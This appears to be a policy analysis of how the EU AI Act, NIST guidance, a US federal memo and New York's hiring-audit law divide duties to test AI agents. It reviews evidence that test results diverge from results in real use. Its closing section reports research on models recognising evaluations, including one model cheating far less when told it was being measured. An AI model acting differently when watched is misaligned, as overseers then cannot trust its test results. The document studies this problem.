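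In the United States, the goal of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is for agents to work securely on behalf of users and with each other. The American National Standards Institute's announcement, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists the initiative's three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

Much of the work that followed, up to early December, concerns security and identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. In November, NIST released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. This work should help an employer control which accounts an agent can open, but it is much less relevant to whether the agent should rank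 people.

American security guidance is clearer about who sets the limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is also voluntary, defines an incident partly by whether an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise controls that "the operator" has imposed to define the intended scope of the task. The operator therefore has to define that scope, explicitly or implicitly, before anyone can identify a breach. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. For incidents generally, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a matter to clarify.

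Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published what Nannini and colleagues call the first national governance framework specifically for agents. It is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. The organisation chooses suitable uses, limits the agent's tools and permissions in advance, and makes named people accountable. It would therefore also write the description of the deployment context.

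An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 divided the work further. One of its ten principles for managing agents is *validated deployment*, which means that tests and release criteria should match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. The developer builds the test environments. The deployer sets criteria for its intended context and decides how much autonomy to allow. Outside evaluators then check the agent in realistic conditions.

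This is the most sensible of the available arrangements, because the developer knows how to build a test and the deployer knows the work. But it is difficult for an employer with 40 staff, which may not know how its recruiter uses the agent.

### Do the existing EU rules suffice?

In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares. The spokesperson was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development of the most advanced AI, so the remark was about powerful models more than office software. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also thinks the legal powers are sufficient, but argues that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise to use them quickly.

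The Act's broad definitions support this side. Legislators defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need rewriting whenever designs changed, and agents meet every part of the definition. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion about untraceable drift also supports the Act. If a provider can't show that its product stays within the limits it assessed, existing law bars that product from the market once the high-risk duties apply.

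Gardhouse and colleagues disagree that this is enough. They argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that a boundary can be drawn around a system when it is deployed, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. These assumptions are harder to apply to an agent with a memory, new tools and several suppliers. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market, which makes it unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that causes damage during testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also sees a practical limit, since if the Office restricts a model, its provider can say it has shut that model down and now uses another.

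The Commission is right that the AI Act covers agents, but the Act requires little testing unless an agent is high-risk. For other agents, Nannini and colleagues looked for another EU law that would require a safety check before sale. The general product safety rules probably don't apply to software that isn't part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act can require protection against attackers, but not that an agent avoid harming people in normal use. More staff at the AI Office wouldn't change what the law can require.

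## How testing duties are divided between developers and deployers

The AI Act places nearly all testing on the provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company that sells the nursing software must test it before the sale, and the hospital that buys it must use it properly and monitor how it works. This division leaves out a test of whether the software works at this hospital before anyone there relies on it, which many buyers would expect someone to run. The division still seems natural, since the company knows the software and the hospital knows its applicants.

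### What a deployer must do

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the software, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the software on them. If the hospital has reason to believe that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the authority.

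The hospital's closest equivalent to a testing duty is to ensure that the input data, to the extent it controls them, are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. This wording fits recruitment poorly, because the input is one nurse's CV at a time and the hospital doesn't choose who applies. A sensible reading is that the hospital shouldn't upload only the first page of each CV, or give Polish CVs to software meant for German ones. A hospital could meet this duty without learning that the software ranks returning nurses too low.

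None of the Article's 12 paragraphs requires a deployer to measure performance in its own setting before use. Monitoring starts only when the software is ranking real applicants, so it can reveal a problem only after some applicants have been treated badly.

A provider could indirectly require local testing by stating in the instructions for use that each hospital must first run the software on 100 past applications. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so the test would arguably be compulsory. A careful provider has good reason to do this, since it would learn about settings it could never test itself. But a careless provider could use the same instruction to pass its own testing on to customers, so authorities should check that the provider's tests came first.

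A local test can be much smaller than the provider's because it only has to detect large problems. In the earlier invented example, the software placed only 65% of suitable returning nurses in the top half of its ranking. Suppose a hospital finds 30 returning nurses among its past applicants whom its recruiters judged suitable, and runs their CVs through the software along with those of the other applicants. If the true rate is 65%, the hospital should expect 19 or 20 of the 30 to rank in the top half. There is only about a 0.2% chance that 27 or more would, which is a result that would look reassuring. A large hospital could run this test in an afternoon, but a small clinic might need years to collect 30 such applicants.

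Few deployers seem likely to volunteer to test a system's performance before use. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says deployers of high-risk systems commonly believe that compliance is the vendor's job. The practitioner calls this a misconception. The Act does make deployers responsible for oversight, logs and monitoring, but it leaves performance testing before use to the vendor.

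### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

Under the text in RGPD's *Article 27*, some deployers must also assess how a system on the Annex III list may affect fundamental rights before they deploy it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

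The deployer begins the assessment by describing the processes in which it will use the system. It also identifies the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. Nowhere else does the Act require a deployer to write something close to a description of its deployment context. A public hospital, for example, could record that one recruiter handles 600 applications a day, which the provider may not know.

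But the hospital can complete the assessment without running any CVs through the software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". Deployers can also reuse parts of the impact assessment they did under data protection law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a hospital that copies an old assessment may describe how it handled applications before it bought the software.

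The office agent's customer, an ordinary private employer, normally doesn't have to do this assessment at all.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer does have to test if it takes over the provider's role. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on sale. Here a contract can allocate the duties differently.
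- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on all the duties of the old one, including risk analysis, representative data, thresholds and the conformity assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies these rules to several cases. In one, a retailer buys a system whose provider has assessed it for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, so the retailer would need a new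 conformity assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the system to every job it advertises, retrain it on the last 12 months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr points out that a provider can decide how many of these changes to cover in its initial assessment. Covering all retail jobs and a range of cut-offs requires more testing at the start, but makes customers less likely to have to repeat the assessment than if the provider covers only one job and one cut-off.

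General-purpose systems have no initial assessment to compare the change with. In Schnurr's clearest case, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system when it licenses a general-purpose system and builds a tool on it that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. In a second case, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand. Schnurr finds it less clear whether this company has become a provider.

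The recruiter with the office agent falls between these two cases. She has built nothing, but the agent does the ranking. The Commission's draft guidelines propose that an agent already counts as high-risk if its provider advertised it for everything. If so, the provider has to test it and the employer remains a deployer. If the agent isn't high-risk, the employer's role depends on whether it has changed the agent's intended purpose.

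Article 25 expressly says that deployers can modify the purpose of a general-purpose system, which suggests that using it for something new can sometimes count as a modification. If only the provider's intention counted, as one could argue, the rule would cover little beyond companies that repackage the system. But Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate duties. An employer would then owe a full conformity assessment because of something one employee typed into the system.

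A workable rule would treat an employer as a provider if it chose the use itself, or if its managers knew about the practice and allowed it. Under that rule, the first recruiter to try ranking candidates with the agent wouldn't make her employer a provider, but an HR department that did so for every vacancy would. The rule would also give managers a reason not to ask what their staff do with the agent, unless it covered practices they should have known about.

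An AI system's purpose may change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, an agent told to fill a post by Friday might start ranking applicants without being told to. Schnurr says the rule on changed purposes is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. CERRE (2025) had already observed that agents shift much of the relevant risk to deployment choices, which is where the Act requires the least testing.

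The Commission must issue guidelines on subjects including Article 25 and substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and the July amendment added the deployer's duties in Article 26. In December 2025 the Commission said that the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines in 2026, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on these subjects as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have come out by early December.

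### What the first provider still owes

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider stops being responsible for that particular system, but it still has to help. Under the text as amended in July, this help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system meets the requirements
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
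- "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation"

This improves on the original Act, which required only "necessary information" and "reasonably expected" access and left the parties to argue about what those terms meant. An employer that decides to use the office agent for hiring could now ask whether the agent makes more errors on scanned CVs, and could request a test account to run old applications without sending emails. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets.

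The amendment also allows fines for a company that withholds the help it owes, under the same paragraph that covers a provider that skips its own duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament negotiators wanted sanctions and wanted the cooperation duties to cover suppliers of general-purpose models. The final text includes both.

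However, when the original provider clearly rules out high-risk use, it narrows the product's purpose and also ends its own duty to help. An employer that ignores the exclusion may have to carry out every test the Act requires, with no right to the documentation or the test account.

This rule makes proper testing least likely when the product was never designed for the job. A provider that has ruled out hiring, and given up the revenue from it, can fairly argue that it shouldn't have to support customers who hire with its product anyway, and that the employer could buy something else. Even so, requiring the provider to share one item from the list, the information about known failures, would take little effort and might persuade the employer to stop using the product for hiring.

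According to Schnurr, the exclusion rule leaves several things open, including where the exclusion must appear and whether the provider needs technical safeguards to back it up. The July amendment, which came after Schnurr's paper, settled neither question. It also left a possible contradiction between the exclusion rule and the rule on suppliers, which contains no such exception. An original provider that has no duties under the exclusion rule might still have to cooperate under the supplier rule if a customer builds its product into a high-risk system.

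### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component to specify in writing what information, access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), CERRE's companion paper, describes what a supplier might have to share about its tests. For accuracy, this could include average performance, how much performance varies between settings, what tends to make it worse, and how the supplier measured it. For risk management, the supplier could state which risks it looked for and how widely it tested. These details would be far more useful to the office agent's provider than an entry listing the model as suitable for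 "assistants and agents".

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing test results under a confidentiality agreement, and letting an authority or trusted third party check the most sensitive material. The last option would need more legal support, because Article 25(4) requires suppliers to enable the provider's own compliance and does not mention sending information to anyone else instead. Schnurr also wants suppliers to announce changes unprompted, since a provider can't request information about an update it doesn't know about.

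The written agreements work badly for long supply chains. Suppose a recruitment company builds a high-risk product on the office agent. It has a contract with the agent's provider but none with the company that trained the model. Schnurr therefore recommends that each company obtain the information it needs from its own supplier. This is practical, but detail can be lost at each step. The model developer might report a 12-point drop in accuracy on scanned documents, while the recruitment company might be told only of "reduced performance on some inputs".

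With agents, there may be no chain of contracts. An agent can connect to a search engine while working, and the search company won't know that its results are helping to rank applicants. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases and recommends that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system have duties. They should also be able to rule out high-risk uses, unless their conduct shows that they knew about the use and accepted it.

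CERRE's series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and the recommendation suits companies that supply general services. Even so, a search engine's operator could probably promise little of use to the maker of a recruitment product it doesn't know about. The provider should test the agent with the search engine connected, or disconnect it. Testing each part separately can't replace this in any case.

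Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, the second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthesia, the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, and the fourth helps allocate beds. The first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The anaesthesia and alarm systems now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them with, so they may get worse although nobody has changed them. Perhaps none of the four has undergone a substantial modification. Only the hospital sees all four together, and Article 26 doesn't require it to test the combination.

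### Who must test the office agent

The table shows how these rules apply to the office agent once the high-risk rules are in force. "Employer" means the company whose recruiter ranks the 200 applicants.

| What to test | Who has the access and data | Who must test it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model could help with severe harms, such as cyberattacks | Model developer | Model developer, if the model has systemic risk |
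| Whether the agent handles email, documents and calendars correctly | Agent provider | No one, unless this is part of a high-risk purpose |
| Whether the agent ranks applicants accurately and fairly in general | The provider has the agent, and employers have the CVs | The provider if hiring is part of the intended purpose, or the employer if it has changed the purpose; otherwise no one |
| Whether it does so for this employer's posts and applicants | Employer | No one, unless the employer has become the provider |
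| Whether this recruiter notices its mistakes | Employer | No one before use, unless the employer has become the provider |

No one has to run the fourth and fifth tests, even if everybody agrees that the agent is high-risk and its provider obeys the law. The provider's tests only have to suit the general setting it describes, such as office jobs in Germany.

The model's developer has no duty to run these two tests. A company that fine-tunes the model doesn't take on that duty by passing the one-third compute threshold.

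The employer has nearly everything it needs for both. It holds old applications, knows whom it interviewed and can watch its recruiter work. But it usually lacks someone who knows how to design the test, and a legal reason to pay for one.

### US federal agencies as testers

The United States has tried giving the testing duty to the organisation that uses the AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on things such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. The memorandum also calls for an impact assessment, continued monitoring and trained operators, and gave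 agencies a year to comply.

A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital that bought AI to help choose treatments would therefore have to run the system and observe its effects. A public hospital in the EU would have to describe the effects it expects, but wouldn't have to run the system to check them.

The memorandum requires an agency to test an AI product even when the agency has no access to the source code, model or data. The agency can send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and obtain the results.

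For many questions the first method is enough. To find out whether the office agent ranks returning parents fairly, an agency needs CVs and rankings, not the model's parameters. It could submit the same CV with and without a two-year gap and compare their rankings. If the agent ranks the version with the gap lower, only the vendor could investigate why. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the test cases and could adjust the product to them, so an agency should withhold some cases from the vendor.

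An agency's chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. The agency also decides for itself whether its test conditions resemble actual use. The memorandum doesn't bind private employers, but it shows that an organization can be required to test AI before using it even if the vendor doesn't hand over its model.

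### New York City's hiring audits

New York City put a testing duty on private employers. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, they may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Rankings count as an output of such a tool, so the office agent could be covered if the recruiter relied heavily enough on its list.

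The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The result is the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though it may then face a claim under discrimination law. The audit doesn't examine whether the selected candidates were suitable for the job, and it has no category for people returning from a career break.

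The employer is responsible for the audit, but the data may come from elsewhere. The city's rules let an auditor combine historical data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before, so a first-time user can satisfy the law with an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data instead.

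Pooling employers' data can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 20% of both groups. At the tenth, it selects 20% of men but only 8% of women, perhaps because that employer's job advertisements emphasise unbroken experience. The pooled selection rates are 20% for men and 18.8% for women, so all ten employers can publish an impact ratio of 0.94, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40.

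Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer without a covered tool has nothing to publish, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. An outsider can't tell an employer that doesn't use AI from one that uses it and has decided that the law doesn't apply.

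The city's enforcement didn't resolve the doubt. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the responsible city department received only two complaints about such tools in the two years to June 2025. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a law like this, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool was involved.

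### Who is in a position to test

The main argument for putting the duty to test on developers is that they know the system and can repair it. One good test by the office agent's provider can also serve a thousand customers, and an authority can supervise one provider far more easily than a thousand employers. New York's experience supports the point about supervision.

The argument for giving testing duties to deployers is that they know the setting. Reed and colleagues find that nobody has a complete picture, because developers know a model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know best how they will use it but may be unaware of those limitations. They would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, but recognise more clearly what its suppliers contribute to the risk.

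*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a June 2026 article on the same problem, builds on four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For the office agent, these principles do not all assign the duties to the same company. The provider controls the model version, while the employer controls the permissions. The provider could foresee the agent's use in hiring in general, but not that this recruiter would read only ten CVs. Both companies benefit, and the provider is usually much more capable of running a test. It would make little sense to assign every test to one company on the basis of a single principle.

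Contracts could divide testing duties case by case, but small employers usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, which can disclaim accuracy and require the customer to check every output. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers, but Article 25 doesn't provide for similar terms between providers and ordinary deployers, who probably need them more.

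A better division would assign each test to whoever can run it. The provider would test the general task and supply a small kit for testing in the employer's own setting, with instructions, a safe test account and a list of known weaknesses. The employer would add 50 or 100 of its own past applications, watch a recruiter use the results and tell the provider what went wrong. For a high-risk system, the Commission could recommend this in its guidelines on Article 26 without new legislation, but the guidelines probably couldn't make it compulsory. An employer that bought the agent for email would still have to find out that its recruiter was using it for hiring.

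## Evidence that test results differ from results in use

Under the AI Act, usually nobody has to test whether the office agent works for a particular employer's applicants. This would matter less if a provider's general tests reliably predicted results elsewhere. Researchers have checked such predictions for a few products, and some of the predictions were badly wrong.

A gap between test results and results in use has three likely causes. The testers may have described the wrong context, such as drafting emails when a recruiter uses the agent for hiring. They may have described the right context but sampled it badly, for instance by testing clean CVs when an office receives scans. Or the context may have changed after the test, perhaps because applicants started writing their CVs with chatbots. The cause matters because adding test cases can fix a poor sample but not a wrong description.

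### A sepsis alarm that often came too late

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

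Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 63% for the model, based on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019.

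Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the tool's lower accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted.

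Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two teams had defined the onset of sepsis differently. But a doctor needs the warning before ordering antibiotics, and Epic's definition did not account for that. Analyzing 405,000 encounters could not correct this wrong description of the context.

The alarms were also less useful than one might expect from an AUC of 63%. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, gives the model's sensitivity as 33% and its specificity as 83%. About 7% of the Michigan patients had sepsis, so among 1,000 patients the model would flag 23 of the 70 with sepsis and about 158 of the 930 without it, which means only about one alarm in eight would be correct. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model caught just 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed.

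Michigan is only one hospital, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of Epic's sepsis model with AUCs from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%, the top of the range Epic reported.

### A second version that matched its developer's figures

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and that version's results are the best evidence here that a developer's test can predict performance in use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version. Epic's own validation at three sites had found AUCs of 83% to 86%. The AUCs at the four health systems were 82%, 85%, 90%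 and 92%.

When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician's first relevant order, where the old version had failed, the new version still had AUCs of 80% to 90%. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, so easier patients don't explain the improvement.

Epic had addressed the earlier problems with its method. Each health system had also adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, so the model was partly fitted to the local context. The study can't show how well the model works without that adjustment.

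Even here, the AUC gave hospitals only part of the information they needed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or get far more false alarms. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The study also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as missed, the share of cases the model caught would fall from 60% to about 42%.

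Epic gave the researchers its validation figures in February 2025, after all four systems had switched, so the figures weren't a forecast recorded in advance. This objection has limited force, though, because all four results are at or above the bottom of Epic's range, give or take a point.

### Adding a person to a medical chatbot

A chatbot's answers depend on what its user types, whereas the sepsis model calculates its score from hospital records. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what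 to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then had language models play the patients. VentureBeat reports that the researchers told these simulated patients to use lay language, keep their messages short and not invent symptoms.

| Who consulted the model | Relevant condition named | What the test still left out |
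|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the model got the whole scenario | 94.9% | The user |
| A simulated patient | 60.7% | How people omit details and misread answers |
| A person playing a patient | At most 34.5% | Real illness, pain and worry |

The control group, who did not use the chatbots, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, more often than people who used them. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, but people using them were right in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

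According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when tested alone, but in only 65.7% of conversations with people, partly because they left out important facts. One participant with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. Participants also missed correct answers that GPT-4o had given, because its replies often mixed good and bad suggestions and many people picked the wrong ones.

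Medical exam questions didn't predict how well the models would do with real users. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the models did better on the exam questions than with real users in 26 of 30 comparisons, and that exam scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to results below 20% with users. Testing with simulated patients closed more than half of the gap between the models' results alone and their results with real people, but the results were still far too high.

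Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the comparison with models "alone" is somewhat misleading, since experts had probably written the models' queries. She is right that the models did not work alone. But many benchmarks have the same flaw, because someone who knows which facts matter writes the questions.

The study has other limits. Its participants were acting, and the researchers used the models without the instructions and interface of a consumer product. All three models are now old. The 60-point gap isn't an estimate for current products, since it might be much smaller for a newer chatbot that asks where the pain is. But it does show how much a test can miss by leaving out the user. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls for testing such systems with real users before release, as with new medicines.

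### The same agent, five times

Tests of AI agents can also leave out the repetition that is ordinary in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the same tasks five times each. One set of 165 tasks involved web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The other had 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking.

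For each task, the researchers calculated outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent solves 80% of its tasks every time and never solves the rest. Another solves every task in four runs out of five. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second only 0.36. Only the first agent's failures are predictable enough for an employer to plan around.

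Consistency was low for all 15 models. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes it harder to check afterwards what they did.

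The researchers also reworded each request five ways without changing its meaning, and made tools fail or return data in a different format. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many were sensitive to the rewording. A provider might get good results when testing the office agent with "rank these applicants", while a recruiter who writes "put the strongest people first" gets worse ones.

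Recent models broke fewer rules, such as those on checking a customer's identity, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But on the browsing and reasoning tasks, they were no better than earlier models at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much test results vary. They didn't follow any of these agents in a workplace, so they didn't measure how far test results differ from results in use. They used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. They also set most models to vary their answers as little as possible, so results could vary more in ordinary use. The variation they found is evidence of poor sampling, because even a benchmark with the right tasks covers very little of what users will do if it runs each task once, in one wording.

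### What agent developers publish

For most agents, outsiders can't compare tests with use at all, because they can't find any test results. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025:

- Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
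- For 25, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests.
- For 23, there was no information about testing by third parties.
- Nine had published results on capability benchmarks.

Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish safety tests. But according to the AI Agent Index website, testing the model alone is not enough for agents.

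The least information was available about the products most like the office agent. Among agents for business workflows, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, whose agents are configured by business customers. HubSpot therefore can't anticipate every deployment context, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. HubSpot had an outside firm test Breeze's resistance to break-ins but published neither the method nor the results.

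A company with an empty entry may still have done testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some developers may also have published more since the end of 2025. Still, an employer choosing an agent can use only the information it can see or obtain by contract.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

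A published result is useful only if the test measured the right thing. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for how well a score reflects the ability the test names. Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford medical study, also led the review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier. He and his colleagues found that only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

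Many benchmarks also reuse questions from exams for people, which can hide a model's weaknesses. If an exam bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers, such as those in a company's accounts.

Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. The customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier study had found errors in 24 of them. The models were much more accurate on the other 26, so the full benchmark had understated their accuracy.

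The review covers conference papers up to 2024, and its expert reviewers agreed only moderately. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. But the review does show that a buyer can't assume a benchmark called "reasoning" or "office skills" predicts those skills at work.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Even if a provider tests with real CVs, real recruiters' requests and a realistic mailbox, the test still differs from use because language models can often detect that it is a test. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, though less well than people.

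Later work found signs of this ability in many more models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports it across 37 open models and attributes it mainly to instruction-following training rather than model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

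Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

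When behaviour does change, it can change in either direction. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Both have some recent support:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one test saying that it measured agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the previous version barely moved. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative.
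- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests of agents with similar situations in actual use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

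The OpenAI comparison by Hsu and Arnesen is the more informative of these because it includes actual use. It suggests that a safety test can make a model look less safe than it is in use, perhaps because the model mistakes the test for a test of persistence and continues despite a warning.

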